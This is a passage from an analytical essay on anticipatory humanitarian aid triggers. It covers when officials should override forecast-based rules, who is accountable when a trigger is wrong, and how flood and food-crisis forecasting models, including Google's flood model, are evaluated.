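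Newer studies have not settled the matter. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of an American bail tool. Showing judges the tool's recommendations did not make their decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judges with the tool, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. This seems to be the reverse of what Angelova and colleagues found, but the courts and the tools were different. The value of an override depends on how good the people using it are compared with the model, so a result from one court can't show whether a drought official should be able to override a trigger.

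In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that they were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Unlike the staff in Allegheny County, they had little information beyond the application to help them notice that something was wrong.

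People may also get worse at a task once a machine helps them with it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it for other patients. The share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. But if the effect is real, it is a problem for any scheme in which people follow a trigger for years and then have to recognise a season when it is wrong.

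### What people can know that a model doesn't

The most useful overrides come from people with information the index lacks. Before Nigeria's election, local partners told agencies that young men would carry goods home from the main road only for supporters of their own party. In Somalia in 2019, a resident of a camp for displaced people told Turnbull and colleagues that the signs of a coming cholera outbreak were unusual heat, late rains, and well water turning from sweet to salty and bitter, a change that no seasonal forecast includes.

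People are less likely to improve on a trigger's decision if they have only the information the model uses. If a forecaster has already allowed for the chance that the rains will recover, an official who overrides the trigger for that reason is counting the same possibility twice. A broken gauge, a locust swarm or a newly closed border is a much better reason, because the rule couldn't account for it. Designers could ask anyone who overrides a trigger to name a fact missing from the index. That would discourage overrides based on a hunch, though it might also exclude some experienced people who can't explain why they are worried.

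People also need to understand the model's forecast. In the Philippines, the Red Cross sent out maps of expected typhoon damage 72 hours before landfall, with text explaining their uncertainty. Van den Homberg and colleagues report that recipients still read the maps as exact forecasts. Someone who treats a 60% chance as certain is unlikely to look for signs that the forecast is wrong.

If people keep overriding a trigger for the same reason, that reason probably belongs in the rule. Cholera teams in Somalia were already monitoring the water level and saltiness of wells, so a future trigger could include both.

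Levine and Gogerty (2025), in *Twelve ways to take anticipatory action to scale in conflicts*, argue against tying all funds to one set of national triggers. They say that in places with recurring crises, local authorities and communities often know better when and how to act, and a plan is essential but "dangerous to stick to". They also warn that even good anticipatory action may fail in these places. In some crises, researchers could not identify what anyone should have done differently, even with hindsight.

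### When delay and favouritism come back

Discretion takes time. Turnbull and colleagues found that an average of 11 days passed between the first warning and a decision to fund an anticipatory alert. The panels are fast. One approved £200,000 within 26 hours of an alert, according to Start Network's *929 Tanzania (Anticipation of cross-border displacement due to conflict)* (2025). Most of the 11 days must therefore have been spent gathering evidence and agreeing to raise the alert, work that a trigger's designers do months beforehand. Only five of 209 Start Fund projects began before the crisis did. Most of the 209 were ordinary responses that could not have started early, but five is still low for a programme that had made 34 grants for acting early.

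Panels can also delay aid for reasons unrelated to need. In May 2024 a committee unanimously refused an alert about people displaced by conflict in Nigeria. Start Network (2024) records that the committee thought the crisis suited the fund but wanted agencies to coordinate more. The agencies resubmitted the alert within the week, and a committee unanimously approved £300,000. Better coordination may have been worth a few days' delay, but people who had already fled may have waited longer for aid as a result.

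Fixed triggers don't guarantee speed either. In Djibouti in 2023, money from the federation's emergency fund arrived seven days after the official notification of a flood trigger, so the Red Crescent there had to start with its own money. The forecast flood never came. The federation's review counted five activations of its simpler plans. The hazard followed in only three, and in two of those the trigger fired much closer to the event than planned. Four late or wrong triggers out of five give little reason to prefer fixed triggers to human judgement, although five cases are too few to say much about triggers in general.

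Favouritism is harder to measure. Start Network's 2018 review found that the most senior member often steered the committee, and that in almost half of the approvals the committee cited trust in the agency that had raised the alert. Trust can be a reasonable shortcut when there is an hour to decide, but relying on it may put small or unfamiliar agencies at a disadvantage. Committee members also have a reason to be generous to one another, because their own agencies will raise alerts too. The review does not show that members traded favours, and they refused about a third of all alerts, which suggests that they were not simply approving each other's requests.

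Letting a government override the trigger creates a more serious risk. Levine and Gogerty explain that agencies in conflict zones often tie funds to weather data to keep politics out of the decision. If a government is fighting in a region, an override would let its officials withhold aid from people there and blame doubts about the forecast. A one-way override, which can only release aid, would prevent this, but officials could still use it to send aid to their own supporters. Someone outside the government should therefore at least share the decision.

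### Does anyone keep a record?

No humanitarian body appears to publish a record of its overrides and what happened after them. The Anticipation Hub maintains the fullest public data on frameworks and activations, according to Development Initiatives' *Falling short?*. OCHA publishes framework summaries, technical reports on its triggers and announcements of activations, which the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *What is anticipatory action?* lists by country. These sources show when agencies acted, but not systematically when officials blocked a trigger that had fired or when staff acted without one.

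The Start Fund comes closest, because it publishes refusals as well as approvals. A typical entry, Start Network's *906 Somalia (Displacement due to Conflict)* (2025), gives the date of the alert, the amount requested and the start of the committee's reasons, which include concern that the agencies had raised the alert late. The rest is behind a login, and the public entry doesn't record what happened to the displaced people afterwards.

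A single framework would produce too few cases to judge its reviewers. If people reversed 15 decisions in 100 seasons, one drought trigger would take a century to produce the 15 reversals in the example above. At the same rate, the 262 frameworks active in 2025 would produce about 39 reversals a year, so agencies could learn a great deal by pooling their records. The Start Fund had refused 11 of its 33 anticipatory alerts by early 2019, and it could start by checking how many of those 11 were followed by the expected crisis.

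## Who answers when a trigger is wrong?

Pooled records of misses and overrides would help agencies learn, but they would not oblige anyone to answer for a mistake. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a group of citizens. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

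This definition of accountability is narrower than the everyday one. An agency that publishes its trigger formula is transparent, but it is accountable only if a specific forum can question it about the formula. Consulting villagers while designing a plan doesn't count either, because it gives them no power to judge what the agency later does. Bovens counts bad publicity as a consequence, as well as formal penalties, and points out that ombudsmen who can't punish anyone are often good at securing redress.

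### The Philippine typhoon model

Van den Homberg and colleagues use the same three elements (actor, forum and consequences) to analyse the Red Cross typhoon trigger in the Philippines. A Netherlands Red Cross data team called 510 built the trigger's machine-learning model and trained it on 27 past typhoons. The model used about 40 predictors, including wind speed, rainfall, the slope of the land, roof materials and poverty. It predicted whether a typhoon would destroy more than 10% of the houses in each municipality.

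According to PreventionWeb's *Philippines: Typhoon early action protocol summary* (2019), the original plan's trigger fired if the forecast 72 hours before landfall put more than three municipalities above 10%. Local committees then chose the households.

The developers made many choices before the model produced any forecast. They left out some measures of vulnerability because no one had the data for every municipality. They used the number of households living rent-free on a plot as a proxy for informal settlements. They used the same housing and population data for every typhoon, so the model couldn't account for a town having rebuilt with stronger roofs since the last one. When they compared candidate models, they preferred one that raised false alarms to one that had trouble identifying real damage.

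Van den Homberg and colleagues hold 510's developers primarily accountable for the design. But the developers made the critical decisions together with the German and Philippine Red Cross and, to a lesser extent, a working group of government agencies, UN bodies and charities. A validation committee then approved the whole plan in November 2019, after asking for a few minor changes. The table shows who could hold these actors to account.

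| Actor | What it answers for | Forum | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510's developers | Data, model and preferred type of error | Validation committee | The committee rejects the plan |
| German and Philippine Red Cross | How they used the trigger and what they learned | Validation committee | They have to revise the plan |
| German and Philippine Red Cross | Results | Donors, such as Germany's foreign office | Donors withdraw funding |
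| All of them | Whether aid reached the right people | People in the typhoon's path | People stop trusting the Red Cross |

The people with the most to lose have the least power to punish a mistake. They can't reject the plan or withdraw funding. If they stop trusting the Red Cross, they may ignore the next warning, which would hurt them more than it would hurt the Red Cross. Van den Homberg and colleagues found that workshops and discussions covered which early actions these people would prefer, but found no explicit accountability to them while the plan was being written.

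510 also submitted its model to outside reviewers, as the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Peer review of 510's typhoon model and its use in the Philippines* records. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Model Report*, the reviewers asked for a clearer explanation of how the probabilities and thresholds fitted together, more information about the data's sources, and a definition of acceptable variation. But 510 had volunteered for this review, and only the validation committee could stop the Red Cross from using the model to draw on its emergency fund.

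It is less clear who answers for how people use the forecasts. When decision-makers treated the damage maps as exact, the developers could point to their written warning, and a mayor could reply that nobody had checked whether the warning made sense. Van den Homberg and colleagues put the burden on the people who develop these systems. They think developers should discuss the design and results with users instead of relying on a written explanation.

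### From the official to the designer

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes a similar change decades earlier, when the Netherlands automated its student grants. At first, officials had great freedom in deciding each case. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head refused a grant after seeing the student arrive by car. In the mid-1960s, officials began using computers to store records and print letters. By the early 1980s they were mostly pressing a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided applications without them, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected.

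Automation removed the officials' discretion, but somebody still had to decide what vague terms in the law meant and how to turn them into code. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers, legal staff and IT experts had become the policy makers. A prejudiced official could treat one student unfairly, but a designer's misreading of the law would affect every student in the same position. This happened with travel expenses, and an administrative court rejected the designers' interpretation.

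Triggers move responsibility in the same way. If a relief official decides in May whether to send aid to Chad, people can ask the official to explain the decision. With a trigger, the official can reply that the forecast did not reach the threshold. Investigators who examine only the day of the decision will find that everyone followed the rules, so it is more useful to ask why the designers chose that forecast and set the threshold at 20% of the region, perhaps years earlier. When a contract fixes the conditions, as with the World Bank's pandemic insurance, the people who negotiated it share the responsibility.

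### Many hands

Suppose a municipality receives early aid only if a model forecasts that a typhoon will destroy at least 10% of its houses. The model forecasts 4%, so nobody there receives early aid, and the typhoon destroys 14%. An old census had made the roofs look stronger than they were, which lowered the forecast by five percentage points, and an error in the predicted storm track had lowered it by another five. Correcting only one error would have raised the forecast to 9%, still below the threshold. The team that chose the census and the team that supplied the track can therefore each truthfully say that the municipality would have received no early aid even without their error.

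This is an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson rejects the two teams' excuse because accepting it from one would mean accepting it from both, leaving nobody responsible. He instead counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the result had the other sufficient cause been absent, a test that both mistakes meet.

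Someone can help cause a mistake without being to blame for it. Every storm forecast contains some error, so the forecasters may have done nothing wrong. The team that chose the census would have a weaker defence if it knew that many people had rebuilt their homes since the census was taken. Under Thompson's standard, a manager can be to blame if they foresaw that mistakes of that kind were likely, even if they didn't foresee the exact one.

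Bovens lists four ways for a forum to assign responsibility when many hands contributed to a failure. It can hold responsible the organisation, its head, any of its members, or each person according to their contribution. Holding the organisation responsible is surely best for a family that was left out, because the family shouldn't have to work out whether the census or the storm track was wrong before asking for help. But it may give the person who chose the census little reason to be more careful next time. Judging each person by their contribution is fairer, but it requires an investigation that the family can't carry out.

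Thompson also proposes that an organisation appoint particular people, before anything goes wrong, to look for flaws in its structure and to fix them or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the failure. The EU's AI Act also assigns duties in advance, with separate ones for those who develop a system and those who use it.

Thompson wants these overseers to be both knowledgeable and independent, and admits that the two requirements conflict. The typhoon plan's validation committee was knowledgeable, and van den Homberg and colleagues report that it always asked whether a simpler rule would do. But its members came from the international federation, the Red Cross's climate centre and national societies running similar schemes, so they were judging a method their own organisations had adopted. The outside reviewers, who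 included doctoral researchers, were more independent but had no continuing responsibility for the model.

When two agencies share a model, more organizations are involved in the trigger. OCHA designed its own Philippine typhoon framework in 2021 using 510's model, according to *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*, from the UN's disaster risk office, UNDRR. By then the developers had trained the model on more than 60 events. Sharing saves money and gives more people a reason to look for mistakes. But a single mistake could also cause both agencies to miss the same municipality, where people might have expected one agency to help if the other didn't.

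### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is hard to trace, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, and this protects the technological system.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room's designers had left out the indicator, and the managers had known for weeks about a clogging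 problem that helped start the accident. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish argues that they were blamed far out of proportion to the control they had.

In the Philippine scheme, local committee members and Red Cross volunteers are probably the most exposed to blame for a wrong trigger. Neighbours know who drew up the list of households, but few will have heard of a data team in The Hague. If the model leaves out their municipality, they may well complain to a volunteer who had no say in it. This is a guess, but African Risk Capacity did something similar when it blamed Malawi's settings instead of its own drought model.

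The power to override can also leave an official to blame for a mistake they couldn't have caught. Suppose an official has an hour to confirm a forecast and sees only the model's final map. If the census data behind the map is wrong, the official has no way of knowing, but investigators can still ask why nobody stopped the mistake. The official's signature then shields the designers from blame without making anyone safer from the typhoon. An agency that wants a person to answer for the decision has to give that person enough time and information to disagree.

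### Why a fixed rule can make accountability easier

Automation can also improve accountability. Bovens and Zouridis point out that a computer will not look out of the window to see whether a student came by car. They also cite research showing that officials' decisions complied much better with the law when software fully supported them. Many officials who use their own judgement leave little evidence of their reasons. When a Start Fund committee pays partly because it trusts an agency, its decision is hard to check because nobody else can repeat the judgement.

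Anyone can compare a published trigger with what the agency did. In October 2022 the Philippine Red Cross asked to activate its typhoon plan with 56 hours' notice, less than the plan required. The *Philippines Typhoon Paeng EAP Early Action Update* records that the Red Cross received an exception. Acting late was probably better than not acting, but people could recognize this as an exception only because the plan had specified the notice period. A written rule also exposes choices that officials often leave unstated, such as 510's preference for false alarms over misses.

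This is a strong argument, but it mainly helps establish whether an agency followed its rule. Malawi's drought policy initially paid nothing, exactly as its formula required, and the formula was wrong. To find that kind of mistake, a forum has to understand the model and have its own evidence about what happened. 510 published its model online, which helps specialists but is not much use to a farmer. The Dutch system for speeding fines shows another limit. A prosecutor used to be able to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing. The new law removed that possibility, so the authorities applied the rule more consistently but could no longer consider a good excuse.

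A published rule is therefore best seen as evidence for a body that can hear complaints, such as a court or an auditor. It gives that body a clear standard and gives someone who was denied aid a specific decision to challenge, but it can't help much if that person has nowhere to take the complaint.

### Why people denied aid rarely have a forum

When people have a forum to challenge a system, they can stop it entirely. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to predict which people on benefits were likely to commit fraud. A group of civil society organisations sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague banned the system for breaching the European Convention on Human Rights. The challenge also required people to know that the system existed. Van den Homberg and colleagues contrast the Dutch case with emergencies in poorer countries, where data protection laws may be weak or missing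 and local groups may lack the power to challenge an international agency.

Many people who receive aid don't know when an agency is using AI. For *Equipping communities for accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Maubert, Kemp and Haykowska interviewed 12 practitioners and held two workshops with others. One practitioner described people's awareness of what happens to their data as "almost non-existent". Staff often couldn't explain it either. Hotlines and complaint boxes are common, but agencies mostly designed them for problems such as late deliveries. Local staff may also be unable to correct a record in a database that another organisation controls. In Ukraine, people automatically became ineligible for national support if their applications for international aid had failed. They could not appeal or have their details removed.

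The study is small and relies on practitioners rather than people who had sought aid, so it can't show how common these problems are. But triggers probably make the first problem worse. Someone whose grant application is rejected is usually told, whereas people in a municipality below the threshold never applied, receive nothing, and may not find out that a decision was made.

Even people inside the selected area may struggle to tell why they were left out. In November 2025 the Philippine Red Cross activated its plan before Super Typhoon Uwan (Fung-wong). The trigger that fired used the national weather bureau's wind forecast, not 510's model. IFRC's *Early Action Protocol Activation Report* (2026) describes a plan to strengthen 224 houses. Workers finished 176 and handed out 13 more kits that they couldn't install because of worsening weather. The report gives an installation rate of 93%,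 which matches 176 of the 189 kits distributed. Against the original target of 224 houses, the rate was 79%.

Much of the shortfall was in one province, Quirino, where private roads blocked access to some areas, according to IFRC's *Early Action Protocol 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Money from the federation's emergency fund arrived two days after the storm hit, so the Philippine Red Cross had to use its own funds and buy some supplies on credit. A family that received nothing could have been left out because of the wind threshold, an out-of-date list, a committee's choice or blocked access. A different person is responsible for each of these, and the Red Cross's own review found that roles were unclear and that the ways for communities to give feedback were weak. The follow-up survey asked 155 recipients about their kits, which helps show whether the kits worked but not whether the right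 families got them.

Someone who missed out on aid because of a faulty CERF trigger could not normally sue CERF or OCHA in a national court. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the UN, including both of these bodies, "immunity from every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives that immunity. The Convention doesn't protect the Philippine Red Cross, which is not a UN body, but a family suing it would still need to show that they had a legal right to the aid.

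The UN needs immunity because a government at war with part of its population could otherwise use its courts to stop the UN from helping those people. In return, the Convention requires the UN to provide another way of settling private disputes, such as claims for compensation. But the UN can interpret this duty narrowly. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, in an outbreak that killed nearly 10,000 people, the UN refused to consider the victims' claims because it said they involved political and policy matters. In 2016 an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity even though the UN had offered the victims no alternative. If the UN could reject claims about an epidemic that its own personnel started, it seems unlikely to accept one about where it set a drought threshold.

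An organisation with immunity from courts can still create its own forum for complaints. The World Bank's Inspection Panel, created in 1993, investigates complaints from people who believe a Bank-funded project has harmed them. It can't award compensation, but it reports to the Bank's board, which can demand changes. Malawi's appeal to its insurer's board worked in a similar way, though a village would find such an appeal much harder than a government did.

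### What humanitarian bodies and critics propose

*Humanitarian AI revisited* (Spencer, 2024) reports that dozens of aid agencies were developing AI applications by 2024. Proposals for making them accountable differ mainly in who they would give power to.

Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham of the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative argue in *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* (2026) that agencies should not use AI to determine who gets aid unless the people affected can appeal and a human has clear authority to reverse the decision. Reviewers would also need to understand the system's limits and see records of its inputs and outputs. Vinck and Pham want enforceable legal obligations covering matters such as how long agencies keep data and how they respond to harm. They also warn that budget cuts could push agencies to adopt AI for speed and savings while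 making its decisions harder to challenge.

Their condition would be difficult to apply to a typhoon trigger, which leaves only 72 hours to strengthen roofs. A week-long appeal would come too late, and a family can't easily appeal against a decision about its whole municipality. But agencies settle much of the plan months earlier. The Red Cross could publish its household lists before each typhoon season and let people challenge them then, which would also help with outdated lists. Local governments could challenge the threshold and the data when the plan comes up for renewal. After the storm, a review could compare the forecast with the actual damage, and a reserve could help municipalities that the model had missed.

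Maubert and colleagues want communities to take part in decisions about technology from the start, and they have written a guide with questions people can put to the organisations that use the technology. People who helped to design a system are more likely to know what to ask when it fails, but participation isn't accountability in Bovens's sense, and the guide can't force an agency to answer. Maubert and colleagues also welcome work on common standards, including SAFE AI, a project of the CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They argue that affected people also need a direct way to hold agencies to account.

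The Philippine Red Cross has made more modest changes. In February 2025 it reviewed its typhoon and flood decisions from the year before, including cases where it had not activated its plans. A review of activations alone can find false alarms but not misses. Its review of the November 2025 typhoon recommended written agreements with local governments on who does what, and a more regular way of using community feedback. These steps would make it easier to establish who was responsible, but they would not create a forum with power over the Red Cross.

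The government could provide a forum for accountability. The provinces of Quirino and Quezon are discussing whether to pay for similar roof-strengthening from their own budgets, so voters there could hold elected officials responsible for the results. Officials may not want this, since Van den Homberg and colleagues report that Philippine government agencies were reluctant to act on forecasts because they would have to answer publicly for anything that went wrong. If a forum punishes every false alarm, officials will go back to waiting for the disaster before they act. It would be better to judge them on whether they chose the threshold for good reasons and corrected known faults, because even a well-designed trigger will sometimes be wrong.

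## What changes when a learned model supplies the forecast?

The Philippine typhoon model was trained on data from 27 storms. Google's flood model was trained on data from thousands of river gauges and covers more than 150 countries. Nigeria's government and the UN have included it in a trigger for the Benue River. The trigger also uses the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European model that calculates river flow from equations for how water runs off land and along channels.

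### The flood trigger in Adamawa

Adamawa is a state in northeast Nigeria where the Benue often floods low-lying communities. In April 2025, Vice President Kashim Shettima launched a national plan for acting before disasters. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria Launches Plan to Prevent Floods During Rainy Season*, weather and emergency agencies were to combine their data in a "trigger group" and forecast floods up to two weeks ahead. The government and its partners approved a framework for the Benue in July.

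The trigger fired within weeks. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) records that GloFAS forecast a flow of at least 3,132 cubic metres per second within five days at Wuroboki, a point on the river. That figure is presumably the threshold. Nigeria's hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed the forecasts, and the UN released $7 million, with $5 million from CERF and $2 million from the Nigeria Humanitarian Fund, which paid only Nigerian charities and the Nigerian Red Cross.

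Anticipation Hub's *The UN and partners deliver anticipatory actions ahead of floods in Nigeria* (2025), written that week, says the forecasts reached the thresholds on 7 September, but WFP and Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025) give 8 September. The 7th was a Sunday, so the most likely explanation is that the forecast crossed the threshold that day and officials activated the framework on Monday.

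The lead times are harder to reconcile. WFP describes a five-day forecast but also says that the framework specifies a lead time of 14 to 20 days. Google's model can't give that much notice, because its forecasts stop at seven days. The longer period may apply to an earlier stage of preparation, or it may be the notice that the planners hoped for. In either case, the September decision relied on a five-day forecast. The water took somewhat longer than five days to peak, at least along the rivers as a whole. *Flood alert* (Ewepu, 2025) reports the hydrological agency's warning on 18 September that the Niger and Benue had reached their peak levels.

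### Which model fired?

WFP attributes the activation to GloFAS alone. The Anticipation Hub says the framework also draws on Google's Flood Hub, the public site for the company's forecasts, and Google's Matias (2026) says in *How governments and organizations are leveraging Google's AI breakthroughs for crisis resilience* that OCHA's programme in Adamawa uses those forecasts. Neither source reports that Google's forecast reached a threshold in September 2025, so the activation is evidence about a conventional model, not AI. A better example of AI forecasting comes from Kogi State, further down the river, where Matias says the charity GiveDirectly used Google's forecasts to send families cash before a flood.

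These accounts also leave unclear whether one model was enough to fire the Adamawa trigger or both had to agree. The choice can matter more than which model is better. Suppose 20 seasons in 100 bring a damaging flood, and each model alone would catch 14 of them and raise 8 false alarms in the other 80 seasons. If the models' errors are independent, and a miss again costs 300 and a false alarm 100, the results are:

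| Trigger fires if | Floods caught | False alarms | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen model reaches its threshold | 14 | 8 | 2,600 |
| Either model does | 18.2 | 15.2 | 2,060 |
| Both models do | 9.8 | 0.8 | 3,140 |

Requiring both models to agree is the worst of the three rules here, because it misses about half the floods. The three rules' real results would be closer together, because both models rely on European weather forecasts and will tend to be wrong together when those forecasts are wrong.

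### What the review found

WFP sent about 8,800 households roughly $139 each within 72 hours, and UN agencies and charities gave some form of help to about 350,000 people. In November more than 50 officials, aid workers and technical specialists met in Adamawa's capital, Yola, to review the activation. OCHA's workshop summary, *Nigeria*, records that the cash arrived before the flood, which came as predicted. The participants' priorities included an early review of the framework, clearer roles for the agencies that produce and issue warnings, and a trigger with several layers, which would help with the confusion over lead times.

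One correct activation is weak evidence that a trigger is accurate, especially in a place that floods so often. The Nigerian Red Cross had a separate flood plan for Adamawa, which GloFAS data triggered on 9 September 2024, according to Anticipation Hub's *The Nigerian Red Cross Society acts to protect people ahead of floods* (2024). A rule that paid out in the second week of September every year, without a forecast, would have released money at almost the same time as the triggers did in both years. A forecast is worth having if it does better than a fixed date, and two seasons are too few to show that it does.

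### Scoring a flood forecast

Researchers have tested both Google's model and GloFAS on thousands of rivers, but they disagree about what the results mean. *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds* (Nearing and colleagues, 2024) reported that the Google model's forecasts up to five days ahead were at least as reliable as GloFAS's estimates of the same day's flow, even on rivers without gauges.

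Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *When are AI models ready for deployment*, reran the evaluation with stricter definitions and concluded that the model was much less accurate than Google's paper suggested.

Both teams used three scores. Precision is the share of alarms that a flood follows, so it falls as false alarms increase. Recall is the share of floods that the model catches, so it falls as misses increase. The F1 score combines them:

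*F1* = 2 × *precision* × *recall* / (*precision* + *recall*).

A model with a precision of 60% and a recall of 30% has an F1 of 0.4. This is below the simple average of 0.45, because F1 penalises a model that does well on one score and badly on the other.

All three scores depend on what counts as a hit. Google's team compared the model's forecast with a threshold based on the model's own simulation of the past, and the measured flow with one based on past measurements. The team counted a forecast as a hit if both crossed their thresholds within two days of each other.

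In an invented example, a model consistently underestimates a river's flow. The 5-year flood (the flow that the river exceeds once in five years on average) is 3,000 cubic metres per second in the measured record and 2,500 in the model's simulated record. One September the river peaks at 3,200 on the 10th, and the model shows a peak of 2,700 on the 11th. Each flow is above the 5-year flood in its own record for a single day. Google's team would score this as a hit, because both flows exceed their thresholds and the peaks are a day apart.

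Li and colleagues changed two things. First, they held the model to the measured threshold of 3,000, so its 2,700 counts as a miss. Second, they required the forecast and the flood to fall on the same day, which makes the flood a miss even with the model's own threshold. The forecast for the 11th presumably counts as a false alarm too, so one forecast that was a day late would produce two errors.

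When Li and colleagues made only the second change, requiring same-day matching but keeping the model's own thresholds, the median F1 across rivers for 5-year floods fell from about 0.42 to under 0.20. They also pooled the rarest floods from all 5,065 rivers, because only about 260 had a 100-year flood in their records. The table gives the pooled results for estimates of the current day's flow.

| Size of flood | Floods missed, Google's definition | Alarms that were false, Google's definition | Floods missed, stricter definition | Alarms that were false, stricter definition |
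|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 66% | 68% | 94% | 93% |
| 50-year | 79% | 79% | 95% | 98% |
| 100-year | 86% | 83% | 94% | 99% |

### Does same-day matching suit a trigger?

Same-day matching makes sense for estimates of the river's current state, because a warning is useless if the model shows a flood today that happened two days ago. Li and colleagues tested only such estimates, and they distinguish errors in timing from how far ahead a forecast warns.

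For a trigger like Adamawa's, though, same-day matching is too strict. Suppose a forecast predicts a flood in five days and cash takes three days to arrive. Families get the money just in time if the flood comes two days early, and have longer to prepare if it comes two days late. Google's two-day tolerance is about right for early floods but stricter than necessary for late ones. A better score would count the trigger as correct if a damaging flood came at least three days after the trigger fired and within, say, two weeks.

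The objection to the thresholds is also weaker for triggers. Forecasting services often compare a model's output with the model's own past output, because this cancels any consistent bias. On the invented river, a designer who knew the model underestimated the flow would set the threshold at 2,500, and the trigger would fire correctly. The measured threshold matters much more to someone who needs to know how high the water will actually rise, such as an engineer protecting a power station.

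The alarming results for 100-year floods don't show how often a trigger would fail in such a flood. If the model forecasts a 20-year flood and a 100-year flood arrives, the forecast counts as a miss at the 100-year level, but a trigger set at the 5-year level would still fire. Li and colleagues, who attribute a version of this argument to Google's team, reply that some plans use higher thresholds, including a 20-year threshold in Zambia, and that officials need to know a flood's size to decide whom to evacuate.

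The figures above 90% are a poor guide to how a humanitarian trigger would perform. Even under Google's own definition, the model missed about two thirds of the 10-year floods, and about two thirds of its alarms were false. These were estimates for the current day, and forecasts five days ahead would be less accurate.

GloFAS scored lower than Google's model under both ways of setting the thresholds, so none of this is a reason to prefer it. Li and colleagues object that GloFAS is a weak benchmark, because models tuned to a particular river often beat global ones. Where a good local model exists, it should be the benchmark. Many rivers that flood poor communities don't have one, and a mediocre forecast may be the best available there.

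### Google's reply and its new model

Nearing and colleagues answered the criticism with a formal comment in 2026, by which time Google had replaced the disputed model. *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) cites both the criticism and the comment.

*Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts* (Cohen, Amira and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2 of Google's model, which Flood Hub now uses. This version takes in forecasts from GraphCast, an AI weather model, as well as conventional ones, and it can keep working when some of its weather data are missing. Google trained it on nearly 16,000 gauges, about three times as many as before.

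Cohen and colleagues tested it on more than 1,200 rivers using a score called the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

*efficiency* = 1 − (*the model's squared errors* / *squared errors from predicting the average flow every day*).

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the long-run average scores 0. Seven days ahead, version 2 had a median score of 0.64 on rivers whose gauges it had trained on and 0.48 on rivers it had never seen. The old model's median on the unseen rivers was 0.37. On the rivers version 2 had trained on, its six-day forecast was not detectably worse than the old model's estimate for the current day. On unseen rivers, this was true only one day ahead. *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources* (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026) describes a smaller gain, with the new model's seven-day forecasts about as accurate as the old model's five-day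 ones.

The new model is clearly better, but these tests don't settle the dispute. They score flow forecasts for every day, and most days have no flood, so a model can improve its average score by getting ordinary days right while still misjudging the peaks. Cohen and colleagues found that the GraphCast data made forecasts follow the river's rises and falls more closely but also vary less. They explain that AI weather models tend to smooth out extremes because their training rewards a small average error.

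Dams also make floods harder to forecast. Version 2 improved less on unseen rivers with large lakes and reservoirs. Its daily inputs all describe the weather, so they don't directly show when an operator is about to open a gate. The Benue enters Adamawa from Cameroon, where the Lagdo Dam holds back part of its flow. Nigeria's hydrological agency could learn about a planned release by phone, which is a good reason to have the agency confirm the forecast. Its own measurements may also help. Matias reports that a pilot with Nigeria and three other countries improved forecasts in areas without gauges by adding local flow data to the global models.

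### Forecasting food crises

Machefer and colleagues use machine learning to predict whether a district will be in a food crisis, which is much closer to what aid agencies care about. A food crisis here means phase 3 or worse on the five-phase scale that ends in famine. The models forecast three, six and nine months ahead, using monthly data from 80 countries between 2007 and 2024. The inputs include rainfall, vegetation, food prices, conflict, displacement and past disasters.

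The models predict the official assessments from two systems, the IPC and the US-funded FEWS NET. In places where the classification changed over time, the best model scored 0.87 for the IPC and 0.84 for FEWS NET on a measure that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Random guessing would score the share of cases that are crises, typically about 0.5 for the IPC and 0.35 for FEWS NET. The models also beat a forecast that repeats the last assessment, although for FEWS NET one of the two leading models did so reliably only in places where conditions changed.

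Learned models could be especially useful where nobody has done an assessment recently, or where a government disputes the result. When the researchers withheld the previous assessment from the models that can handle missing data, no score fell by more than 7 percentage points. A conventional trigger that relied on that assessment would have nothing to compare with its threshold.

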